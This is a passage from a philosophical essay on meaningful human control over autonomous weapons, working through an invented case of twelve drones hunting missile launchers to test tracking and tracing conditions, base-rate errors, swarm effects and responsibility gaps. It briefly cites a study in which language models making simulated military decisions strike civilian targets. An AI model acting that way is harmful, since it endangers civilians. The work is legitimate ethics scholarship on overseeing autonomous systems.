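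The drawback is that a weapon can then be outside meaningful human control even though someone is fully responsible for everything it does. Meaningful human control still serves to keep people responsible, but it also requires a weapon that can act on the right reasons, even when a commander is guilty of what the weapon does.

The normative reading also depends on a disputed view of what reasons are. Reason internalists think that a person's normative reasons always depend on that person's motivations. If they are right, a commander who does not care about civilians may have no reason to spare them, and her weapon might still meet the tracking condition. Veluwenkamp notes that some internalists avoid such results by appealing to the motivations people would have under ideal conditions; others accept them.

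Finally, the normative reading may be too demanding. Soldiers fighting an unjust war arguably have a strong reason not to attack at all. A drone that never mistook a lorry for a launcher would still not respond to that reason, but it seems wrong to call the drone uncontrolled because its government started an unjust war. Anyone who adopts the normative reading has to limit it to certain reasons.

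### Is the condition too permissive?

Critics can object that if anyone's reasons will do, the tracking condition rules out almost nothing. A weapon that works as intended follows its designer's reasons, and one that satisfies its user follows the user's. Only a malfunctioning weapon would fail the condition, and ordinary reliability tests already look for malfunctions.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the reasons must be relevant. They say that deciding whose reasons are relevant means deciding which norms and values the system should follow, so people who accept the condition may disagree about whether a given system meets it. This reply answers the objection only once somebody specifies the norms. They specify some for self-driving cars, which they say should obey all the traffic rules that the public authority sets and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual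 driver's idiosyncratic interpretation of them. It is hard to see why a commander's disregard for the law should count for more than a driver's. If it doesn't, the unlawful commander's weapon fails the condition.

They could also accept that the condition is permissive. On their account, people can use a controlled weapon wrongly, and other rules already forbid the attack. That is reasonable if the aim is only to define control. It is less satisfactory if states write "meaningful human control" into a treaty, because a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers would satisfy this part of the treaty as long as its users did not want it to distinguish them.

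Baum and colleagues argue more specifically that the relevant reasons come from the roles of the person who delegates the task. In their example, a professor has a duty to supervise her students because she is their supervisor, whether or not she wants to. Her reasons are normative, so software that follows only what actually motivates her is not under meaningful control. They are also hers, because they come with her position, so software that follows them can be said to track her reasons even if the underlying moral considerations apply to everyone.

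The idea carries over fairly well to war. Commanders have to protect civilians because of their position, whatever they want to achieve. Many people also think a field commander's role does not include deciding whether to go to war, which would explain why fighting an unjust war does not by itself put every drone outside meaningful human control.

However, Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who delegates, and a lethal play involves several people. Military hierarchy settles some conflicts between them. The rules of engagement override the operator's wish for speed, and the law overrides those rules. Hierarchy does not settle every conflict, because a lawful order can still be wrong.

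The most useful reading for the twelve drones is therefore normative and based on roles. The relevant reasons are those that ought to guide people in their roles of planning, authorizing and carrying out an attack, including those given by the law and lawful orders. The wishes of operators and commanders count only within those limits, and tracing determines who is responsible. This departs from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on the unlawful commander, but it means that a weapon cannot come to count as under control because someone cares less about its victims. This reading is also easier to test, because testers can check before a launch whether the drones act differently when a civilian lorry takes the place of a launcher, without knowing what a particular operator will want on the day.

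## Can a goal-based strike order satisfy tracking?

The operator of the twelve drones can know some of the relevant moral reasons before launch, such as where the nearest clinic is. Others arise during the 40 minutes of flight, when the operator can only recall the drones, and only while the radio link holds. The lethal play satisfies the tracking condition only if the drone team responds well enough to both kinds of reasons.

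### Reasons known at launch and reasons that arise in flight

One can test a weapon for tracking by asking whether it would have acted differently if a morally relevant fact had been different. The table applies this test to the drones in the example, which have a map of the area and its exclusion zones, a clock, and software that recognises launchers. One of the three protected sites is a clinic.

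| Morally relevant fact | When people can settle it | Would the team have acted differently? |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher is outside the 10 km box | Before launch | Yes, if the drones know their own position |
| The 40 minutes are over | Before launch | Yes |
| The launcher is 200 m from the clinic | Before launch | Yes, if the map is right |
| The vehicle is a lorry | The target class before launch, each vehicle only in flight | Usually, depending on the software |
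| The crew is surrendering | In flight | No |
| The crew is lying wounded beside the launcher | In flight | No |
| A family has stopped next to the launcher | In flight | No |
| A ceasefire has begun and the launcher no longer matters | In flight | Only if the operator hears of it and the link still works |

Even the confident answers at the top depend on people keeping the information current. Suppose the clinic's staff moved their patients to a school 2 km away last week and nobody updated the map. The drones would avoid the empty clinic and might strike next to the occupied school, because they respond to the circle the operator drew, which matches the clinic's location only if someone keeps it up to date.

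Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example from the Falklands War. In their account, a British naval defence system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because it was a French type that allies normally used, although Argentina had fired this one. The system responded to the type of missile, while its commanders cared about who had fired it.

Good information also goes out of date during the flight, because the traffic in the box changes within the 40 minutes.

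The drones would act the same whether a launcher's crew was loading a missile or standing with its hands up, because their software does not represent surrender. To respond to surrender, a drone would have to recognise the gesture from the air and distinguish it from a soldier waving to a colleague. It would also have to track the people separately from the vehicle, because once the crew has surrendered and left the launcher, an attacker must not attack them but may still be allowed to destroy it.

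Better sensors would not let the drones detect a ceasefire, because it is decided elsewhere and news of it can reach them only by radio.

### The same drones in a busy area and a quiet one

Suppose the software finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. These figures, like the others in the example, do not describe any real weapon. If the box contains 10 launchers among 500 vehicles, the drones will on average flag 9.5 launchers (95% of 10) and 9.8 other vehicles (2% of 490). If it contains 10 launchers among 20 vehicles, they will on average flag 9.5 launchers and 0.2 other vehicles.

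The general formula is Bayes' rule, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses for alerts about suspects. Let π be the share of vehicles that are launchers, s the share of launchers that the software flags, and q the share of other vehicles that it flags. Then:

P(launcher, given a flag) = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

| Vehicles in the box (10 are launchers) | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
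|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 500 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 9.5 | 39.8 | 19% |

If twelve drones pick at random from the flagged vehicles in the 500-vehicle box, they will hit about six launchers and six other vehicles.

This effect also occurs outside weapons. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates it for COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. When 17.3% of all defendants commit another violent offence, 47% of those the score flags do so. If only 2% of all defendants did, about 8% of those flagged by the same score would.

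A claim that a drone is "95% accurate" can therefore mean several things. It might refer to the share of launchers that the drone finds, the share of objects it flags as launchers that really are launchers, or the software's confidence in a single identification. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a ground robot that is 95% confident there is an enemy truck in front of it. This figure measures how well the object fits what the model has learned. A commander may be able to rely on it in normal light and familiar surroundings, but in fog the model might mistake every vehicle for a truck, and an enemy might have put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it.

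The setting determines how many other vehicles the drones will meet, and it can also change their error rates. The enemy has some influence over both, by parking launchers in traffic or building decoys. A recognition rate from a trial or a battlefield is little use for predicting the next mission unless it comes with the false-alarm rate, the mix of vehicles and the conditions.

The tracking condition applies to the whole decision-making system, including the decision about where to send the drones. In both the busy box and the quiet one, the software flags 95% of launchers and leaves 98% of other vehicles alone, so the conditionals about a single vehicle hold to the same degree. But the operator has a strong reason not to kill lorry drivers, and the attack will probably hit no lorries in the quiet box and about six in the busy one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the necessary reliability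 to depend on the purpose, and a 2% error rate can be good enough for the quiet box and far too high for the busy one. Whether a system satisfies tracking therefore depends on where it is used, so no manufacturer can certify it for the drones alone.

Engineers can reduce false alarms without changing where the drones search, up to a point. A stricter setting might find only 80% of launchers but wrongly flag just 0.2% of other vehicles. The drones would then flag 8 launchers and about one lorry among the 500 vehicles. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* describes how requiring more matching features quickly reduces false alarms, but past a certain point makes real targets fail to match too. A launcher under a camouflage net might be one of the first to be missed.

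A second look from another drone may help less than expected, because all twelve drones run the same software and a lorry carrying a steel pipe may look like a launcher from every side. If the two drones' mistakes were independent, requiring both to agree would leave 9 launchers and 0.2 other vehicles. But if half of the 9.8 wrongly flagged vehicles are like the lorry, about five will still pass the second look.

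### What a team adds

Each drone might respond to every reason it meets while the team as a whole does not. The simplest case is cumulative harm. Suppose the commander accepts at most three expected civilian deaths for the whole operation, and each drone rejects any strike with more than 0.5 expected deaths. Twelve strikes with 0.4 expected deaths each would all pass this check, but the total would be 4.8.

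The drones could keep a running total instead. After seven strikes the total would be 2.8, and an eighth would raise it to 3.2, so the other five drones would hold fire. This works only while the drones can exchange messages. If jamming stops this, each drone can either ignore the others' strikes or keep to a share of the limit that the commander fixed in advance. An equal share would be 0.25, which is too small for any of these strikes. So the commander has to choose before launch between a team that may exceed the limit and one that may do nothing.

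Tests also need to count harm across the whole operation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) does this for language models that make military decisions in simulations. Its "civilian target rate" is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals. Counting per simulation is right for a team, but an average can hide a disaster, because 30 simulations with one such strike each get the same score as 29 with none and one with 30.

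Many drone teams also have no central place to keep a total. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes a swarm as a group in which each aircraft follows fairly simple local rules that combine to produce complex behaviour. A limit on the whole team has to become a local rule that produces the right total, and it is hard to predict whether a given rule will do so.

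When a drone team reassigns a target, it can lose a reason that one drone has already responded to. Suppose the designers add a camera that detects people, and one drone holds fire because a family is standing next to a launcher. It moves on and reports only that the launcher has not been struck. A second drone takes the target and approaches from the other side, where the launcher hides the family. The team then fails to respond to the family's presence, even though the first drone did. To prevent this, the first drone's message would have to include the reason for holding fire, and the second drone would have to hold fire until it could see that the family had left.

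The drones can pass the test early in the flight and fail it later if they lose the link to the operator. Drones that would have stopped for a ceasefire five minutes after launch would continue the attack ten minutes later if the link were down. Designers can program the drones to abort when they lose the link, but then an enemy with a jammer can stop every attack. This pressure led Sparrow to expect armies to give up human approval.

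Finally, the team may pursue the goal too literally. Suppose the commander orders it to destroy the launchers in the box in order to stop missiles from falling on a city. Destroying launchers usually serves that purpose, but the drones might use four of their twelve warheads on burnt-out launchers while ignoring the lorry that brings new missiles, because it is not in the target class. They might also hit a launcher on the only bridge that the commander's own troops need. In each case the drones track the words of the order but not its purpose. Miller's list of what a supervisor can give a subordinate includes a scale of better and worse outcomes. With such a scale, the drones could give no value to hitting a burnt-out launcher and a large penalty to damaging the bridge. The scale would still leave out any outcome that nobody had thought to include.

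### Smaller areas and shorter times

The most common remedy is to limit the area and duration of the attack. Article 36 argued that larger areas and longer times mean less control in equally complex environments, but the classifier figures only partly support this.

Suppose the operator shrinks the box from 10 km by 10 km to 2 km by 2 km, which is 4% of the area, and the vehicles are spread evenly. On average, the small box contains about 20 vehicles, of which 0.4 are launchers, and the drones flag 0.38 launchers and 0.39 other vehicles. About half the flags are still wrong, and the attack achieves much less as well as doing much less harm. The share of correct flags improves only if the operator has intelligence about where the launchers are and draws the box around them. If the commander authorizes 25 small boxes one after another, the drones cover the original area with the original errors,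 unless someone looks again between boxes.

The facts are less likely to change during a shorter mission, but in five minutes a lorry at 30 km an hour can travel 2.5 km and cross the small box. A crew can surrender in less time than that.

It may be more effective to choose a place or target that rules out the difficult reasons. Uncrewed boats far out at sea, for example, have nobody aboard to surrender and no families nearby. Few military objectives are like that, and missile launchers in a populated area are not.

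### Asking or aborting

Designers can instead make the drones stop when something unexpected happens. Baum and colleagues, writing about AI agents in general, call the conditions for this escalation triggers. They include a high level of uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes, and a pattern that drifts in the wrong direction over many actions. When a trigger fires, the system hands the decision to a person. If the link is down, drones would have to abort. (Directive 3000.09 has its own clause on terminating an engagement or asking the operator.)

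An uncertainty trigger catches only the errors that the software makes with low confidence. If the software classifies a cardboard truck as a real one with 95% confidence, or a steel pipe as a launch tube with similar confidence, the trigger gives the drones no reason to consult a human.

Triggers for the whole team can catch some of the others. If intelligence suggests that there are ten launchers in the box and the drones flag nineteen vehicles, something is probably wrong, even if the software assigns high confidence to every flag. A rule that stops the attack after, say, thirteen flags would have limited the damage in the busy box. But the rule cannot identify which flags are wrong, and the drones may have struck several lorries before they reach the limit. The team could reduce that risk by completing its search before the first strike, but this would give mobile launchers time to leave.

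A trigger can also respond to a reason that the drones do not understand. Suppose they hold fire whenever they detect a person outside a vehicle within 50 m of the target. They would spare a surrendering crew, a wounded crew and a family without being able to tell them apart. The tracking condition requires a weapon only to act differently because of surrender, not to understand it. The hold-fire rule would still miss people who surrender inside the cab, and an enemy could prevent strikes by posting a sentry beside each launcher.

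Answering questions also takes time. Nineteen flags in 40 minutes is about one every two minutes, if they are evenly spaced. An operator who had to answer all of them would be approving strikes again, and the experiments on operators bear on how well people do that. An operator who wanted to avoid this could set the triggers to fire rarely.

### The moral operational design domain

*Meaningful human control*, by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, proposes four properties that a system of people and machines needs to satisfy tracking and tracing. The most important one for tracking is an explicit "moral operational design domain". In the car industry, an operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as dry motorways in daylight. The moral version adds the conditions in which people ought to use the system. For example, people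 can use a hammer as a weapon, but that is outside the domain of morally acceptable use.

Designers have to define the domain explicitly and build in ways to keep the system inside it. For the drones, the "can" part might be daylight, no fog and fewer than 50 vehicles in the box. The "ought" part might exclude residential streets, strikes near people on foot and any attack that would cause excessive civilian harm. Tools for enforcing these limits include geofencing, which keeps an aircraft out of marked places, and envelope protection, which blocks commands that would take it beyond its safe limits.

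This fits well with the idea that tracking belongs to a system in a setting, because the domain describes the setting. It also lets the operator count the vehicles before launch and cancel if there are 500 instead of 20. The drones could keep counting in flight.

But the drones can only enforce limits that their sensors can measure. They can count vehicles, but judging whether civilian harm is "excessive" means weighing expected deaths against military advantage. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the moral limits the hardest to enforce. They mention probabilistic guarantees as one option but warn that these may not hold in the real world. They also expect the boundaries to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and some of what matters is hard to measure. Their solution is for people, not the machines, to decide when to depart from the domain. In the lethal play, nobody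 can make that decision once the link is down, so the boundary has to be sharp before launch, and also strict if the commander wants to be safe.

The other three properties bear on the drones as follows.

| Property | What it asks of the drone team | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines have compatible representations of the task, of each other and of their limits | "Launcher" has to mean a working missile launcher to the drones, as it does to the operator, and the operator has to know what the software confuses with one | Facts that neither side represents, such as surrender |
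| Ability is at least as great as authority, and authority at least as great as responsibility | The drones may strike only what they can reliably recognise, and the operator answers only for what they had the power to change | How reliable "reliably" is; whether operators can really intervene |
| Explicit links connect the machines' actions to people who know their moral responsibility | Each strike has a record that leads back to the human decisions behind it | Whether the strike was right; records that a drone fails to transmit before it destroys itself |

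Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control. But having all four does not guarantee control, and each property is a matter of degree.

### Advance control directives

Under the remaining proposal, people do their careful thinking before the attack because they cannot keep up during it. Devitt models an "advance control directive" on the advance care directives that patients use to say which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. It would describe an autonomous system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is meant for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the applicable law, and who is responsible for what.

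Preparing the directive matters as much as the directive itself. A commander would work through many scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. The simulation would slow down fast attacks so that they could examine each decision. In the field, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, detect departures from the expected conditions, and choose among actions the commander has already authorized.

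Such a directive could address many of the reasons that arise while the twelve drones are in flight. The commander could decide in advance what the drones should do if people appear near a launcher, the link fails, there are far more vehicles than expected, or total expected deaths reach three. This would be a large improvement on an order that specifies only an area, a time limit and a target class.

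Devitt does not argue that any particular autonomous weapon is justified, only that a justified one ought to have a directive. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She reports that advance care directives, the medical version, have been of some use, for instance to dementia patients, but that a great deal of evidence shows they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and it is very hard to discuss all the possible situations in enough depth beforehand. She warns that armies should take this evidence seriously.

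She replies that machines are easier to limit than people, because an autonomous system cannot change its mind about the agreement or depart from the authorized actions. This is an advantage if the worry is that the drones will do something nobody approved. It is a drawback for tracking, because responding to a reason nobody foresaw means departing from the plan. A doctor who reads a patient's directive can see that the patient did not anticipate the present situation and can ask what they would have wanted, but the drones have only the document.

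The analogy is also weak because patients make directives about their own treatment, whereas a commander's directive mostly exposes other people to risk. Devitt answers a related objection, that commanders do not put themselves at risk, by pointing out that they risk moral injury and legal responsibility. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the lorry driver still has no say in the directive.

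Baum and colleagues think that nobody can write down all the relevant reasons in advance. One fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another, depending on what else is true. A group of people next to a launcher is normally a strong reason to wait, but a weaker one if the missile is about to hit a crowded city, and the case changes again if the missile turns out to be a dummy. They therefore recommend revising the instructions repeatedly. People write them, let the system act, inspect what it did, and correct what they missed. This is a sensible way to learn with software that manages correspondence, but with a lethal play the inspection may come after six deaths. Most of the learning therefore has to take place in simulations, which contain only the surprises that their designers included. If current systems failed to meet the requirements, Baum and colleagues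 would postpone deployment rather than relax them.

Even a perfect directive would depend on the drones recognising the situations it covers. Baum and colleagues cite research in which language models handle neatly described moral cases well but struggle to pick out the morally relevant features from a cluttered description. A drone looking down at a smoky road has a similar problem. An instruction such as "Hold fire if the crew surrenders" is easy to write, but it would not protect a crew whose surrender the drones cannot recognise.

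### How much responsiveness is sufficient?

No weapon responds to every reason, so whether the drones satisfy tracking depends on how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the required level varies with context, and that a service robot in health care should respond better to signs of distress than one in a shop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also do not set a level, and say that determining it takes a detailed study of each situation.

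*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores meaningful human control as a weighted sum. Understanding the system and predicting its actions count for 0.25 each, the ability to override it for 0.30, and the time to intervene and the ability to audit its decisions for 0.10 each. The paper calls these weights illustrative and reports finding no published research from which to derive them. A score like this makes people state their assumptions, but it also lets high scores on some items offset low scores on others. If each item runs from 0 to 1, a weapon that nobody can override can still score as much as 0.70.

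For tracking, perfect respect for exclusion zones does not seem to compensate for firing on people who have surrendered, because the people outside the zones gain nothing from it. A better standard would require a minimum level of responsiveness to each serious reason that is likely to come up in the setting. Drones that ignore surrender could then meet the standard against uncrewed boats far out at sea, but not against crewed launchers. Setting the minimum would still be a moral judgement, and people who weigh a missed launcher against a dead driver differently will disagree about it.

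Setting the minimum high also limits what the drones can do on their own. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots with the same main title as Devitt's chapter, finds it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them heavily enough to meet the requirements for human control. But the limits do not have to remove the autonomy that makes the drones useful. In a quiet box around known launchers, the drones would still search, divide up the targets and time the attack without the operator's help.

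By this standard, the strike order in the example does not satisfy the tracking condition in a box with 500 vehicles, where about half the strikes would hit something other than a launcher. It comes much closer in a closed stretch of desert with 20 vehicles, if the drones also share a limit on total harm, abort when they lose the link, and hold fire near anyone on foot. Under these restrictions, the drones would fail to strike some launchers, particularly those whose crews were standing outside to load them.

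## Can the outcome be traced to a person who understood it?

Even drones that hold fire near people on foot and abort when the link fails will sometimes hit a lorry. When they do, the tracing condition holds only if at least one person understood, or could have understood, both (a) what the drones can do and might cause and (b) that others may legitimately blame that person for the results. The obvious candidate is the operator, who makes the last human decision before the strikes.

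### What the operator would have to know

Operators will often authorize a play that somebody else designed. Suppose the launcher play has 60 settings, and engineers and staff officers chose the default values months ago. The operator sets the area, the time limit, the exclusion zones and the number of drones, and leaves the other 56 settings at their defaults, including the confidence score at which a drone treats a vehicle as a launcher. To know what the drones will do, the operator has to understand choices made by people who didn't know where the drones would fly.

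Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, has listed what a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat his list but doubt that officially requiring commanders to work through it means they can do so in practice. With the twelve drones, several people each have part of the knowledge the list calls for.

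| What the general must consider | Who knows it for the twelve drones |
|---|---|
| Range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be present | The manufacturer knows the weapon; the operator may know the area |
| Whether the weapon can comply with the law in this particular place | Nobody, until someone combines the error rates with the traffic |
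| Whether the mission needs closer human supervision | The commander, if told what goes wrong without it |
| Whether anyone can deactivate the drones immediately | The operator, who can recall them until the link fails |
| Whether the enemy could tamper with the software or take it over | Security engineers, for the attacks they have thought of |
| How well the operators are trained | The commander |

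Whether the drones can comply with the law in this area matters most. An engineer knows the false-alarm rate and the operator knows roughly how many vehicles there are, but neither can tell from that alone that about six of the twelve strikes in the busy box of 500 vehicles will hit something other than a launcher.

The operator can satisfy sub-condition (a) without becoming an engineer. An operator who knows to expect six wrong strikes understands the effects of a launch better than a programmer who can describe every layer of the neural network but does not know how busy the roads are.

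### Understanding, or being able to understand

Sub-condition (a) requires that a person either actually understands or is in a position to understand. The difference is large for an operator who inherits a play. Actual understanding means that the operator has seen the trial results, knows what they imply for this area and keeps that in mind when authorizing.

The phrase "in a position to understand" is vague. It could cover trial results kept in the manufacturer's archive, in a 400-page manual on the operator's computer, or in one sentence on the authorization screen. An operator with ten minutes to launch can use only the sentence. On a fair reading, operators are in a position to understand something only if they had some reason to look for it and could have learned it with the access, time and skill they had.

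The looser wording keeps an operator from escaping responsibility by skipping the briefing. But it also lets a weapon pass the tracing condition when nobody expected the six wrong strikes, as long as somebody could have. Someone could then be blamed afterwards, even though no one knew enough to stop the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to help prevent harm, which requires somebody to actually understand. The looser wording is better suited to deciding who is at fault when nobody understood.

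Sub-condition (b) has the same ambiguity. Almost any officer is in a position to understand that people will blame them for a bad attack. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a system may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not see its actions as their own, and they cite work suggesting that people who come to depend on computers for decisions may feel less responsible for the results. Requiring commanders to see the system's actions as their own is stricter than the wording of (b), and more useful, because an officer who privately thinks "the software picks the targets" has less reason to check what the software does.

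### Responsibility for what nobody could foresee

Tracing works for the drunk driver because everyone knows what alcohol does to driving. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that many other cases that seem to call for tracing are different. People seem responsible for an outcome they had no control over at the time, but they could not reasonably have foreseen it at any earlier moment. If so, we have to give up tracing, revise the requirement that people foresee what they are responsible for, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

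Vargas's main example is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off long-serving employees in a rude and insensitive way. Jeff is so used to being a jerk that he does it without reflection, and Vargas supposes that Jeff cannot control it. His responsibility would have to be traced back to when he was 15 and deliberately made himself more like a jerk because he thought it attracted girls, but no 15-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs.

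Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how one describes it. He could not have foreseen firing those employees on that day in that manner, and he might not have foreseen firing anyone. But he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think that is enough. Vargas suggests changing the story so that young Jeff thought he was becoming cool. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that Jeff should still have expected to treat people badly, whatever he called the change. A commander who thinks of the drones as "precision weapons" is in a similar position, unless the manufacturer gave good reason to believe they were precise.

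Fischer and Tognazzini's answer varies by case. Paulina, on her first trip to Florida, takes her two-year-old to a park, sees an alligator heading for him and freezes in fear while it kills him. They think she is probably not responsible, since she couldn't move. If she is, they trace her responsibility to her failure to find out about Florida's dangerous animals before going.

A drone operator who never asked who uses the roads in the box resembles Paulina before her trip, and a strike can be traced back to that failure to ask. But sometimes there will be no earlier fault, and we should then conclude that nobody is responsible, which is Vargas's third option. That conclusion is harder to accept about an army than about a mother in a park, for the reasons Sparrow gave.

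### This bus, or some civilian vehicle

Suppose one of the drones destroys a bus on its way to market. One can describe what the operator might have foreseen in several ways:

- the drones will destroy this bus at ten past two;
- the drones will destroy some civilian vehicles in this box within the next 40 minutes;
- weapons sometimes hit the wrong thing.

Nobody could have foreseen the strike on this bus. With the invented figures for the busy box, the software has a 2% chance of flagging any given civilian vehicle, and the twelve drones strike about 12 of the 19 vehicles flagged, so the chance of hitting a particular civilian vehicle is about 1 in 80. But the drones are practically certain to hit some civilian vehicle, because the box contains only ten launchers and the software nearly always flags more than ten vehicles.

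The operator is still responsible despite those odds of 1 in 80, just as someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy motorway is responsible even though they cannot know which car it will hit.

A sensible rule for weapons is that the person must have been able to foresee the outcome in enough detail to have a reason to choose differently at the time, for example to cancel, wait for the traffic to clear or pick a smaller area. An operator who can foresee about six civilian vehicles in the target area has such a reason. Knowing only that weapons sometimes hit the wrong thing is not enough, because that is true of every weapon, and anyone who had ever handled one would meet the requirement.

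This rule also makes it hard for an engineer alone to satisfy the tracing condition. An engineer who knows the false-alarm rate but not where the army will send the drones has no reason to object to a particular launch. The person who completes the trace will usually know the place where the drones are sent.

The description should also include the scale of the harm. An operator who expects to hit a few lorries with one driver each has not foreseen hitting a bus with thirty passengers. But if a bus crosses the box every afternoon, the operator could have learned this from a timetable and should have checked.

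In the quiet box, with ten launchers among 20 vehicles, the chance that the software flags at least one of the ten other vehicles is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so the operator can foresee a wrong strike only as a possibility. Fischer and Tognazzini would probably count that as enough for responsibility. In another of Vargas's cases, Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his young niece in the air as he always does and fails to catch her. Fischer and Tognazzini hold that he is responsible because he could have foreseen that he *might* drop her. Foreseeing a risk makes a person answerable for taking it, even if taking it was justified. An operator who accepted an 18% risk in order to stop missiles falling on a city might owe the lorry driver's family an explanation without deserving blame.

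Some philosophers think tracing adds nothing here. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence at the earlier choice fully explains why people like the drunk driver are responsible. On that view, an operator who launches into the busy box does wrong at the moment of authorization, however many vehicles the drones then hit. The relatives of the people on the bus will probably want someone to answer for the deaths as well as for the risk. But an investigator would look at the same evidence either way, namely what the operator knew or should have known at launch. (Criminal courts usually demand more, including knowledge and intention, so they may be unable to punish a commander who is morally to blame.)

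### Knowledge and responsibility in different people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everyone means well and tracing still fails. With the drones, an engineer might know that the software wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles and that long pipes often fool it, but assume that where to use the drones is entirely the army's decision. The commander might accept responsibility for the mission but have read that the drones are "95% accurate" and taken this to mean that 95% of strikes hit launchers. The commander would then expect 0.6 wrong strikes out of twelve, when the true figure in the busy box is about six.

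Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition in such a case and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

The conclusion that the drones fail the tracing condition depends on the stricter reading, which requires actual understanding. The engineer could have worked out that people would blame someone who knew about the pipes and said nothing, and the commander could have asked what "95% accurate" meant. If being able to understand is enough, both may satisfy the condition, and the drones may pass even though the commander's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. This is another reason to require that someone actually understands.

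Whether the engineer and the commander can satisfy the tracing condition together depends on how their knowledge is connected. Requiring one person to understand the whole system might seem unfair, since people fly responsibly in airliners that nobody fully understands.

If the commander and the engineer never communicate, their combined knowledge cannot affect the launch, because the commander would authorize the same attack even if the engineer knew nothing. Their separate knowledge therefore should not count as shared understanding.

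If the engineer tells the commander to expect six wrong strikes in a box this busy, the commander has both the knowledge and the responsibility. One person then meets both sub-conditions, so a joint account is no longer needed.

A harder case is a procedure that connects people without putting everything in one head. Suppose the software refuses to start the play if there are more than 50 vehicles in the box, a limit that the engineer chose from the trial results, and the commander knows that the limit exists but not how the engineer arrived at it. The attack now responds to what the engineer knows. If the engineer chose the limit carelessly, the fault traces to the engineer, much as a crash can trace to a mechanic who failed to do a proper repair. This arrangement seems acceptable provided that the commander knows what the limit guarantees, say no more than one wrong strike on average, and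 can refuse to launch without that guarantee. (At 50 vehicles, ten of them launchers, the expected number of wrong flags is 0.8.)

So several people can share the technical knowledge, but at least one person has to understand what it means for this launch and accept responsibility for the launch. This still requires a single person to do both, but that person has much less to learn than Saxon's general.

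### Behaviour that nobody designed

Some failures come from how the drones affect each other. Suppose each drone strikes when it is 80% confident that a vehicle is a launcher. Whenever another drone reports the same vehicle as a possible launcher, the drone receiving the report adds 10 percentage points to its own confidence and reports the new figure. Two drones see the lorry with the steel pipe, and each is 65% confident.

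1. Drone A reports the lorry. Drone B goes up to 75% and reports it.
2. Drone A goes up to 75% and reports it again.
3. Drone B goes up to 85% and strikes.

Neither drone saw anything new, and a drone flying by itself would not have attacked the lorry, so tests of single drones would never have revealed the problem. The engineers who chose the 80% threshold understood it, and those who wrote the rule for sharing reports understood that rule, but no one understood how the two would interact.

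Vargas built Ruben's case in the same way. Ruben would not have dropped his niece without the beer, the excitement of a win, her presence in the house and his habit of throwing her, and he could not have known that these would combine. Fischer and Tognazzini think he didn't have to know that, because he knew that throwing a child in the air is risky.

Similarly, the people who link armed drones can foresee that the team may strike the wrong vehicles without foreseeing how. They also know some limits on the damage, since there are only twelve warheads and 40 minutes. But they may badly misjudge how likely the harm is. Once the drones influence each other, the 2% false-alarm rate from tests of single drones no longer applies to the team, and an operator who relies on it will expect too few wrong strikes.

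The remedy is to test the drones as a team. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt suggests running swarms at high speed in simulation under many different risks and showing people the range of results so that they can develop guidance for use. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can behave predictably enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

A similar point applies to neural networks whose individual errors even their makers cannot predict. An operator who knows how often the software is wrong can still foresee harm, just as a casino can predict its income without predicting each roll of the dice. But the error rate can change in fog or against decoys, and the operator may then know only that it is unknown.

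An operator who launches a drone team they do not understand is answerable for the result, like a person who tosses a coin. They are responsible for the strikes because they launched without that understanding, so it would be strange to say that this operator "understands the capabilities of the system".

### Control gaps and responsibility gaps

So responsibility and control do not always go together, and Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the debate should focus on control. They deny that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps. In their view, a harm that a machine causes is either blameless or someone's indirect fault, for instance a designer's, a manufacturer's or a regulator's. They see the real danger as a control gap, which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable because its control over what it does falls short of the guidance control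 it should imitate.

The two kinds of gap can occur separately in the drone example.

| Case | Is someone to blame? | Is there a control gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows that about six strikes will go wrong in the busy box and launches | Yes, the operator | Yes |
| The engineer and the commander each hold half of the picture | Nobody satisfies the tracing condition on the strict reading; Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would look for whoever should have passed on the results | Yes |
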